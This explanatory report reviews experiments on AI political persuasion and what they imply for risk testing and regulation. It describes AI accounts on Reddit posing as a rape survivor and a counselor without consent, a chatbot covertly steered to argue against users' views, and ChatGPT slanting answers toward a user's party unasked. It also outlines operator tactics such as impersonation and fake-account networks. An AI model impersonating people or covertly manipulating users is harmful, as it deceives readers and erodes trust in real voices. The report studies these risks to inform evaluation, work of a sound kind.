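More than 5,000 Americans who had voted for their own party's candidate, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took part in a September 2021 survey. On each issue, participants saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters learned that Trump had endorsed waterboarding, and some read that a Senate report had found such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence.

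The cues moved partisans toward their leader's position, often by more than the arguments moved them away from it. But the arguments were about as persuasive with the cue as without it. In a model of the form

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{cue} + \beta_2\,\text{argument} + \beta_3\,(\text{cue} \times \text{argument}) + \varepsilon$$

the first two effects were real and $\beta_3$ was close to zero. People seemed to treat the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the results and found that they held up.

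This is compatible with the ChatGPT experiment, because the out-party notices give readers a reason to doubt the source of the arguments, while Trump's view of waterboarding gives a voter no reason to doubt a paragraph about a Senate report.

The influence of party cues also depends on what else people know. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. A party label might therefore matter less in a conversation full of facts than in a short message.

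*Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) came closer to testing a known source against an anonymous one. More than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats took part during the 2020 election campaign. Some heard a recording of Trump or Barack Obama giving a speech for or against immigration. Others heard an actor read the same words and learned only that they came from a presidential speech. The presidents' recordings moved beliefs by about 2 to 8 percent in the direction of the speech, and in nearly all cases the words accounted for most of this shift.

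The speaker's identity added to a speech's persuasiveness in only one situation, when a president argued against his party's usual line to the party's own supporters. Obama's voice made an anti-immigration speech more persuasive to Democrats, and Trump's made a pro-immigration speech more persuasive to Republicans. In these cases, the speaker's identity accounted for 44 to 60 percent of the shift in opinion. Afrouzi and colleagues attribute this to surprise and trust together, since a supporter who hears a trusted leader say something unexpected learns something new.

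If this also applies to AI, a party label would help most when GPT-4 had to argue against its assumed party's usual view. It may not apply as well, because voters have known Trump and Obama for years but have no such history with an AI that adopts a party for one message.

In *Endorsements vs. information*, a series of experiments on COVID-19 messages, partisan endorsements often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, while nonpartisan information often increased it.

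### When nobody discloses the model's side

People may resist an opposing argument even if nobody tells them where it comes from. In a New York University Abu Dhabi study, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. Before giving an opinion on each proposal, a participant either talked with a model for three minutes or had no conversation.

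The researchers had measured the political positions of 43 models, and they picked ones that leaned conservative or liberal on each topic. They told some of these models to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants never learned which side a model was on.

Models told to argue moved people toward their side by 10.6 percentage points more than unsteered models did. The unsteered models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. So a model's own political lean seems to matter little in a short conversation unless someone tells the model to argue.

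Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when the model argued against their own party's side than when it argued for it. The odds ratio was 0.51 (interval 0.31 to 0.83), where 1 would mean equal movement, and the gap was about 6 percentage points. The researchers had predicted about equal movement.

This is weak evidence that a model is less persuasive when its political side opposes the participant's. The result stayed significant after correction for multiple tests only when the researchers pooled all the conversations, and their pilot had a result in the opposite direction. They want it replicated before anyone treats it as established. The unsteered models had a similar odds ratio of 0.55, which is odd because on average they had no persuasive effect to reduce. Nobody told participants which side a model was on, so a label can't explain the gap. Participants may have guessed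 the side from the arguments, or found arguments against their existing views less convincing.

An older experiment found that a hidden slant could sway people from both parties. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. They then had 299 Democrats and Republicans consult it about dividing a city's budget. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved about 6 percent of the budget away from education and a similar amount toward veterans' services.

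People who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as those who didn't. This seems to conflict with the results for bias notices, but Fisher and colleagues did not randomize who noticed. People may also recognize a slant only after the arguments have influenced them, while a notice makes them wary beforehand.

### Whether a known side costs more than an imitated one gains

The ChatGPT notices and the GPT-4 role-play experiment together provide some evidence that an AI can be less persuasive when readers know it is linked to the opposing party. They also suggest that imitating the reader's own party does little to make an AI more persuasive.

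| | Reader's own party | Opposing party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitated in the writing | No clear gain over a plain prompt | Perhaps 1 point less persuasive than a plain prompt, but uncertain |
| Stated in a notice | Not tested in the ChatGPT experiment | 23 to 28 percent less persuasive |

A notice that ChatGPT leaned toward the reader's own party might have made it more persuasive, so the evidence doesn't show that telling readers an AI's political side can only make it less persuasive.

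The two rows may also differ because more participants noticed the cue about the AI's political side in the ChatGPT experiment. There, 76 to 80 percent correctly recalled which bias the notice had mentioned, or that it had mentioned none. In the GPT-4 experiment, role-play changed the party guess of only about 6 in every 100 readers, too few for the experiment to detect even a 28 percent loss of persuasion among them. Perceived party could therefore matter equally in both experiments but have a visible effect only in the ChatGPT one.

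It is also unclear whether the notices worked because of the party they named or because they disclosed a bias at all. They described a slant in the training data, which gives anyone a reason to be careful. A notice that ChatGPT is biased toward the reader's own party would help separate these explanations. It should also make ChatGPT less persuasive if people mainly distrust slanted sources, but have no effect or make ChatGPT more persuasive if they mainly resist political opponents.

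The evidence so far suggests that telling people an AI is biased against their party makes it less persuasive, at least in a short conversation, but that it still persuades them.

### Varying the voice and the label separately

No published experiment appears to have varied the role-play and the party label separately while keeping the model and the argument the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, for example, every chatbot had a party affiliation.

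The missing experiment could borrow the design that Tappin and colleagues used for leaders. A model would write an argument for a policy, then rewrite it in the voice of the reader's party with the same facts and reasons. Half of the readers of each version would also see a party label. The analysis would estimate

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{voice} + \beta_2\,\text{label} + \beta_3\,(\text{voice} \times \text{label}) + \varepsilon$$

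Here $\beta_1$ is the effect of the partisan voice without a label, $\beta_2$ is the effect of the label on the plain version, and $\beta_3$ is how much the voice's effect changes when readers are told the party. A second set of groups would repeat the test with the opposing party.

The combined effect would be the hardest to measure. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, and people's answers before and after the message have a correlation of 0.8. Researchers would need about 2,500 people across the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point average effect of the label. They would need about 10,000 to have the same chance of detecting a $\beta_3$ of 2 points, because its standard error is twice as large.

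The wording of the label also matters. An AI doesn't belong to a party in the way a voter does, so "Written by a lifelong Democrat" would be false. "An AI wrote this on behalf of a Democratic campaign" could be true, but it also reveals an intention to persuade, which reduced persuasion in the UK experiment even when no party was named. To isolate the party's effect, researchers would need a comparison label that names a campaign but no party. They should also include positions that go against each party's usual line, because hearing Trump or Obama rather than an actor made a speech more persuasive only for such positions.

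## How plain prompts compare with human experts

The second half of the GPT-4 experiment suggests that a model doesn't need a partisan role to be a capable persuader. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 wrote messages that were on average more persuasive than those of professional political consultants. In experiments from 2026, newer models instructed to argue from facts were also more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers.

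### Eighteen messages from eight consultants

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited eight people from US political consulting firms who worked, or had worked, on messaging strategy. The consultants wrote three messages for each of the six positions. They were asked to try their best to write a message of less than 200 words that could persuade a reader to agree with the statement. The paper describes these instructions as identical to GPT-4's plain prompt, but that prompt asked for an argument of around 187 words. The difference is probably too small to matter.

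The plain prompt beat the consultants by 3.01 points when the messages argued for a statement and by 2.35 points when they argued against it. The average lead was about 2.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.2.

If the analysis also allows for chance in which messages the experiment used, again assuming a spread of 2 points, the interval widens to about 0.7 to 4.7, which still excludes zero. Hackenburg and colleagues did not pre-register this comparison, but they did pre-register the one between the consultants and aligned role-play.

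In the table, a positive number means that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants.

| Position the message argued for | Plain prompt vs. consultants | P | Aligned role-play vs. consultants | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections are rigged | +4.14 | 0.002 | +6.69 | <0.001 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +3.39 | 0.02 | +4.88 | <0.001 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +6.27 | <0.001 | +5.94 | <0.001 |
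| Elections are not rigged | +0.86 | 0.406 | −1.58 | 0.118 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.07 | 0.948 | −1.13 | 0.181 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | +1.49 | 0.354 | +1.15 | 0.487 |
| All "for" messages | +3.01 | 0.006 | +4.24 | <0.001 |
| All "against" messages | +2.35 | 0.032 | +1.08 | 0.325 |

GPT-4 outperformed the consultants by about 2.7 points with a plain prompt, and by the same margin with aligned role-play when the two directions are averaged.

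The plain prompt's lead averaged 4.6 points on the three positions that Republicans tend to favor (the first three rows of the table) and 0.8 points on the three that Democrats tend to favor. The lead on deportations is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the leads on the other two Republican-leaning positions are.

### Democrats writing Republican arguments

All eight consultants were Democrats, because Hackenburg and colleagues had trouble recruiting conservative ones. In half of the messages, they therefore had to argue for something they probably thought was wrong. A consultant who believes that American elections are fair may not know the best argument that they are rigged, or may not want to make it.

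The researchers compared message lengths to check whether the consultants had put less effort into these messages. According to *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*, the consultants' messages averaged 184 words for right-leaning positions and 188 for left-leaning ones, slightly longer than GPT-4's in both cases.

This rules out only the most obvious kind of slacking. A weak argument can be as long as a strong one, and the word count doesn't show how long a consultant spent looking for evidence or whether they held back. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the consultants may simply have been worse at arguing against their own beliefs, and that conservative consultants might have argued these positions better.

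The results for Democratic readers make this explanation more plausible. Among Democrats, aligned role-play beat the consultants by 12.99 points on rigged elections, 8.43 on deportations and 7.44 on opposition to vaccine mandates. Among Republicans, its leads were only about 0.4, 1.3 and 4.4 points, assuming the two parties count equally in the overall averages. So the consultants fell furthest behind when they wrote for people in their own party about positions that both writer and reader would usually reject.

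This also fits poorly with the similarity principle, since the consultants were Democrats and sharing a party with these readers did not make up for the messages' flaws. But the readers often didn't recognize the consultants as Democrats, so they may not have noticed any similarity.

The fairest comparison is on the three positions that the consultants probably agreed with, where GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive. The intervals extend 2 to 3 points in each direction, so either side could have a modest lead. It is still notable that GPT-4 roughly matched motivated professionals when its prompt was a two-sentence request that assigned it no party.

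Readers' suspicion that an AI wrote the messages is unlikely to have distorted the comparison much. When asked who had most likely written the messages, 25.0 percent of those who read the consultants' messages chose an AI language model, compared with 27.1 percent of those who read GPT-4's plain messages.

### An unfamiliar task

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two other reasons the consultants may have underperformed. Professionals more often write slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals than persuasive paragraphs of 8 to 12 sentences. They may also work in teams and spend weeks or months on a message, whereas the consultants in this study worked alone. The published methods also mention no bonus for writing a more persuasive message.

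Researchers can avoid these problems by using material that professionals have already made. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, in which an advocate argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The video increased the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots with a plain prompt increased it by an average of 21.0 points across four models.

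They had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. So they used the effect of an advertisement from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. That effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.3 for chatbots with a plain prompt.

In these comparisons, the professionals worked in a familiar format, but the chatbots had much more room to argue. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and could respond to objections, while a one-minute video fits perhaps 150 words. The results are useful to a campaign choosing between a chatbot and an advertisement, but they don't show which would persuade better under equal conditions.

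Whether models or people are more persuasive seems to depend on the setup. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier studies had conflicting results, and that contextual factors explained much of the variation.

### Conversations with debaters and canvassers

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported a much more demanding test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four pre-registered experiments covered 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people in the UK. The 295 human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers.

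In the first three experiments, participants exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI about one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The researchers did not tell them which. The median conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes. Participants rated their support for the policy on three 0–100 scales before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

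The design addressed several of the objections to the consultant comparison. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practice for hours, and they competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. Choosing their issues also made them less likely to have to defend a position they opposed.

AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts. In the third experiment, for example, the experts were 19 canvassers from a UK firm whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week early. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group. AI moved opinions by about 12.8 points, which was 5.9 points more (interval 4.3 to 7.5) and almost twice the canvassers' effect.

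In the first two experiments, people were somewhat less likely to drop out of conversations with AI than with humans. This could have biased the results, but AI's advantage remained when the researchers calculated bounds that allow for selective dropout.

In the first three experiments, the researchers gave versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the information prompt that had worked best in the earlier UK experiments, rather than a plain prompt. A plain prompt might have produced a smaller lead over the canvassers. Subtracting the 2.29 points that the information prompt added in the UK experiments would leave a lead of about 3.6 points, but this is only a rough guide because the prompt's effect varies so much between models.

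Still, the instruction was simple. It told the models how to argue and did not rely on imitating a party's supporters.

### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from AppcoUK tried to persuade participants to give money, which is closer to a canvasser's usual work than arguing about the pension age. The canvassers' teams had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

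Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against the canvassers with a different prompt, which told it to explain what individual donations achieve. In the figures published in June, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4 pence. In the November 2026 revision of the paper, the ratio is more than three.

Claude increased the share of people who donated by 6 percentage points compared with the canvassers, and donors also gave more on average. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including helping people plan how to act and building commitment, although it had been prompted to use only one of them.

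The donation result is some evidence that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, although the stakes were very low because the money was a bonus of at most £1. The canvassers also had to type, whereas much of their experience presumably involves speaking to people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rapport may matter more in speech or in person.

### How speed and length affected the contest

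*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* predicted that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. The 2026 experiments tested this by giving the debaters help and taking away some of the AI's advantages.

A coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their past conversations and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They still lost to the unrestricted AI afterward.

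The researchers then restricted some of the models to the debaters' usual pace, about 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. Delaying replies was easy, but models didn't reliably follow instructions about length. The researchers therefore changed the requested length each day so that the overall average would match:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, $p_t$ is the share of the sample already collected and $\ell_t$ is the new target. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, the target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words.

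The coached debaters could tie the AI with this restriction but not without it, so the restriction must have removed a large part of the AI's advantage.

It also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. At the earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims would reduce the AI's effect by about 7.5 points, more than its lead over the canvassers. That estimate comes from other models and may not hold for so many claims, but the quantity of information could plausibly account for the gap.

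Participants' ratings are consistent with this. The restriction lowered ratings of the AI's argument strength and of how much participants had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable it was fell about half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them.

In the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of human and AI persuaders. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was about 1 point and not statistically significant. Its direction depended on whether they included the restricted AI.

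These results don't completely isolate the effect of information. A model that writes longer messages also has more room to answer objections, repeat its main point and explain its reasoning, and slower replies may bore people. The researchers randomized the limits on speed and length together, so they can attribute the loss of persuasiveness to the combination but not specifically to the missing facts. The prompt also told every model to argue with information, so it is not surprising that their advantage came from information.

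Typing also slowed the humans down. A reply of 51 words in 92 seconds is about 33 words per minute, including time to read and think, while people ordinarily speak at roughly 150 words per minute. Experts might therefore close some of the gap in a spoken conversation, where an AI would also have to speak at a pace people can follow. No one has yet tested this with these experts.

The 2023 messages are roughly comparable to the restricted conversations. GPT-4 got no advantage from speed in the 2023 experiment, and its messages were slightly shorter than the consultants'. It was about as persuasive as the consultants on positions they probably believed in. The two experiments differ in almost every other way, but both suggest that experts can be as persuasive as an AI when they argue a case they are prepared to make and the AI can't say more than they do.

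If so, a partisan identity adds little to AI's advantage, because it doesn't give a model more speed or space. The GPT-4 results are consistent with an average gain of at most about 1.5 points from aligned role-play. That is a quarter of the lead that newer models instructed to use facts had over professional canvassers.

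## What this means for assessing persuasion risk

The risk from a persuasive AI depends on how much one exposure changes a person's views, how many people it reaches, and whether they would accept the message if they knew its source. Partisan role-play experiments measure only the first of these, and in the one direct test, role-play made little difference to it.

Evaluators who test a model with a plain prompt probably miss little by leaving out partisan role-play. They could miss more by leaving out information prompts or persuasion training. If they ignore exposure, they may overstate the risk several times over.

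### Three parts of persuasion risk

Suppose a message reaches $N$ people and moves them by $e$ points on average. Its total effect is $N \times e$. If readers knew the source, the message might keep only a fraction $r$ of that effect:

$$\text{source hidden: } N e \qquad\qquad \text{source known: } r N e$$

The difference, $(1-r)Ne$, depends on keeping the source hidden.

Suppose a message moves readers by 5 points and reaches 100,000 people. If aligned role-play added 1.5 points, about the most the GPT-4 results allow, the total effect would be the same as showing the plain version to another 30,000 people. An operator who can post in more places at almost no cost may find it easier to reach those extra readers than to make the message more persuasive.

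In the GPT-4 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured $e$ by paying people to read messages without telling them that an AI had written them. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether a partisan voice helps a message spread, or on how readers would react if they learned who had sent it.

The best estimates of $r$ come from experiments on disclosure. $r$ was about 0.75 when Americans read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and about 0.5 when people in the UK saw a campaign chatbot's instructions. In both cases, people knew they were talking to an AI. Someone who learns that a fellow Democrat was really a program run by a foreign government might discard much more of the message, but no one appears to have measured this.

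### Which prompts to test

Evaluators can't try every prompt, so they need to know which changes are likely to affect the result most.

| Change to the test | Estimated change in persuasion |
| --- | --- |
| Aligned partisan role-play | Between −1.5 and +1.5 points for GPT-4 |
| Facts about the reader | +0.4 points on average |
| Information prompt | +2.3 points on average in the UK experiments, but between −9.4 and +3.3 percentage points for newer models |
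| Persuasion training | Up to +51 percent |

The last figure comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Researchers trained some models on persuasive conversations and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that this kind of training mattered more than model size.

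No single prompt works best for every model. Using only the information prompt would have missed nearly half of GPT-5's persuasive effect, and using only a plain prompt would have missed about a quarter of Grok 4's in November 2025. Evaluators should test both prompts and report the larger effect. They should also retest the prompt that produced it on new participants, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

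Whether a risk assessment should include persuasion training depends on what a misuser could do with the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for severe risks, calls for tests that approximate the most an adversary could get out of a model, including by fine-tuning it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The policy applies this standard to biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others, but the standard makes equal sense for persuasion, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model to persuade. Even without the weights, an operator can generate ten replies and have another model choose the best.

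### An operator who keeps trying

A determined operator would try more than one prompt. OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get from a model. By that standard, the GPT-4 experiment was a modest attempt to measure how persuasive the model can be.

Testing many messages and keeping the best could have a large effect. Suppose the persuasive effects of messages from one prompt have a standard deviation ($\sigma$) of 2 points, which is only a guess. An operator generates 100 messages and shows each to 100 people, asking for their opinions before and after. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points and the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error for each message is about 1.8 points. The expected gain from keeping the apparent winner is then

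$$2.5 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \text{SE}^2}} = 2.5 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{4 + 3.24}} \approx 3.7 \text{ points}$$

The factor of 2.5 is how many standard deviations the best of 100 random draws typically lies above the average.

This gain is larger than any plausible average gain from role-play, but the operator could also get it with plain prompts. One-off tests can therefore understate AI persuasion in general. Role-play has an advantage here only if role-played messages vary more in persuasiveness than plain ones, so that the best ones are better. If their standard deviation were 3 points, for example, the expected gain would be about 6.4 points.

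The argument about party cues is stronger, because a real operator can use them and the GPT-4 experiment deliberately left them out. A test with an explicit party label would therefore be more informative than another test of a disguised partisan voice, especially on positions that go against the party's usual line. Such a test would require deceiving participants, so the researchers would need to tell them the truth afterward.

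### What a false identity can do without better arguments

Impersonation can make an influence operation more effective even if each message persuades no better than a plain one. It can let an operator join a group, such as a private forum for one party's supporters, that would remove an obvious outsider. In the formula, this raises $N$ and leaves $e$ unchanged. The Internet Research Agency gained this kind of advantage by inventing American personas, whatever effect its wording had.

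One operator can also pose as many people. A reader who sees 20 accounts agree may conclude that the view is common or that opposing it would be unpopular. Experiments with a single message can't detect this effect. In the UK experiments, the norms prompt, which had a chatbot describe other people's agreement, gave no clear advantage, but a network of fake accounts lets readers see apparent agreement for themselves.

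A false identity also lets a model present invented experience as evidence. "I'm a nurse and I saw this happen" is no evidence if the nurse doesn't exist, so $r$ should be close to zero for messages of this kind. A reader can still check a statistic about hospital waiting times and keep the conclusion after learning that an AI wrote the message, because the statistic's truth doesn't depend on who cites it.

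The best-known example is an experiment that researchers at the University of Zurich ran on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. From late 2024 to early 2025, the researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without the consent of users or moderators. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After protests and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers said they would not publish the results.

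On this forum, the person who started a discussion can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. According to the researchers' draft, AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate of about 3 percent. The AI rate was about 17 percent for generic comments and 18 percent for comments tailored to details that another model had guessed from the person's posting history. It was 9 percent for comments from a model trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas.

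These figures provide little evidence that AI is three to six times as persuasive as people. The draft never went through peer review, and the researchers did not randomly assign discussions to human or AI commenters. Many of the human comments on the forum took a few seconds to write. A delta is also a public gesture to another user, so it may overstate how much the person giving it has privately changed their mind.

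The results provide even less evidence about role-play. The researchers did not randomize whether a comment claimed an identity, so they can't show whether posing as a counselor helped. Generic and tailored comments were about equally persuasive, which is consistent with the small gains from tailoring in other experiments. The model trained to write like the forum's successful commenters did worst. This weakly suggests that imitating a community's voice isn't enough, but the training may simply have made the model's comments worse.

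The experiment shows that AI accounts with invented lives can take part in a community for months. Reddit banned some of the accounts during that time, but the users they argued with don't seem to have accused them of being AI. The experiment also shows a harm that doesn't depend on persuasion. Once members know that a survivor's story may come from a program, they have reason to doubt the real survivors too.

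### How often persuasion reaches people

Most persuasion experiments guarantee exposure by paying people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a platform similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

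After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) used an unmodified version.
- The overt group (632 people) used the unmodified version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

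The stealth instruction made the model a "proponent" or "opponent" of the policy but gave it no party. The model was supposed to raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fit.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069). The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which is not statistically significant. The overt conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

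Low exposure explains only part of this gap. Four in ten people in the stealth group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues estimate that among people who received at least one stealth argument because of their assignment, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations. The ratio between the two main results therefore splits into two parts:

$$\frac{0.36}{0.034} \approx 10.6 \approx \underbrace{\frac{0.068}{0.034}}_{\text{too few people reached}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.36}{0.068}}_{\text{weaker effect when reached}} \approx 2.0 \times 5.3$$

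The weakness of the stealth arguments mattered more than their rarity. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many stealth arguments as people whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

The comparison favors the overt conversation in one respect, because participants gave their opinions right after it but might have seen a stealth argument weeks earlier. In a separate test on the same platform, an effect on opinions about social media fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations over three weeks. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would drop to about 0.22, still more than six times the stealth effect.

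A careless prompt probably doesn't explain the weak result. The researchers used an automated method to revise the instruction until the model raised basic income often and naturally. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject, so the researchers also added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics.

The stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to keep using it, though they did not use it less during the experiment. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people but also make more of them suspicious.

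The experiment covers one issue, and about half of the participants were registered Democrats, while 16 percent were Republicans. The researchers relied on a system prompt, whereas a company could train its model to persuade. But stealth persuasion was easier than it would normally be, because few people have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

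An operator that openly starts conversations needs to reach far fewer people than one that relies on stealth. If we ignore fading, having an overt conversation with one person in eleven would shift average opinion as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion aimed at everyone (0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.09).

Campaigns are already trying something like this. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI agents that texted voters before the 2026 midterms. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try to change people's minds. Texting lets a campaign bring up politics itself, but voters can ignore the texts. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful but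 much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a message.

### Answers that lean toward the user's party

People also ask chatbots about politics without any campaign contacting them. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers audited the answers ChatGPT gave 160 users in the four days before the midterms. The users lived in five states with competitive Senate races.

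ChatGPT answered the same questions four times through each participant's own account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, which were not given the memory setting, rated every answer from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans). ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes, so the researchers compared the gap between settings with the gap between two answers in the same setting.

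With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. Overall, memory changed an answer's slant by about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The lean came mostly from what the answers emphasized, since only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. These results are preliminary and come from a small sample.

When a model slants its answers toward the user's party, it is tailoring political content, though mildly and without being asked. The audit measured this slant, not its effect on opinions. That effect is probably small, since models in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues had no detectable persuasive effect when they weren't told to argue. Answers that lean toward the user's party may also confirm views more than they change them.

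An audit that uses a fresh account would miss a partisan lean that appears only when the model has a user's history. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent audits could catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in a chatbot's answers, but this works only if auditors see the answers that real users get. Tests may therefore need realistic personas for the user more than a partisan persona for the model.

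Evaluators also need to know how often people ask chatbots about elections. The Princeton researchers cite surveys in which between 8 and 40 percent of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on the survey question. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that elections and voting accounted for only about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Many people may ask about an election, but these questions make up a tiny share of their chatbot use.

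### How companies and the EU treat persuasion

No company framework examined here prescribes particular prompts or personas for testing persuasion, and neither does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it decided that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. The framework covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI now handles persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating misuse. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but the company does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

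A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), does cover the subject. It was published in May 2026 and explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, among four systemic risks. It sets out capability tiers for the other three but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory." The company thinks monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand.

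A good argument for monitoring is that a test before release can't show how many people a campaign will reach. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services. If an operator uses ChatGPT to write posts as a Republican and publishes them on Reddit, OpenAI may see the requests but not who reads the posts or whether they change anyone's mind. It wouldn't even see the requests if the operator used an open-weight model from another company.

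Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is also labeled exploratory. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, and severe harm could reasonably result. This wording fits a persuasive chatbot better than a role-played post, because the post's readers never interact with the model.

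Google DeepMind has done more to develop tests. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a model that the researchers had explicitly told to manipulate them, some talked to a model without that instruction, and others did not talk to an AI. Success at manipulating people in one area, such as finance, did not predict success in another, so a low score on health advice would be weak evidence of a low score on politics. The company based its manipulation tests on models such as Gemini 3 Pro on these studies, but its framework doesn't require the prompts used in them.

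The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories with the most capable models must assess four specified systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. They are also expected to match the methods that misusers could realistically use to make a model behave dangerously. These could include role-play, information prompts or persuasion training, but developers choose which to use.

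This flexibility is reasonable while the best prompt varies by model, but it makes results hard to compare. Two companies could test equally persuasive models and report very different effects because they used different prompts. Regulators could leave the choice of prompt to developers and still require them to publish their prompts and test materials, as Google DeepMind did for its nine studies.
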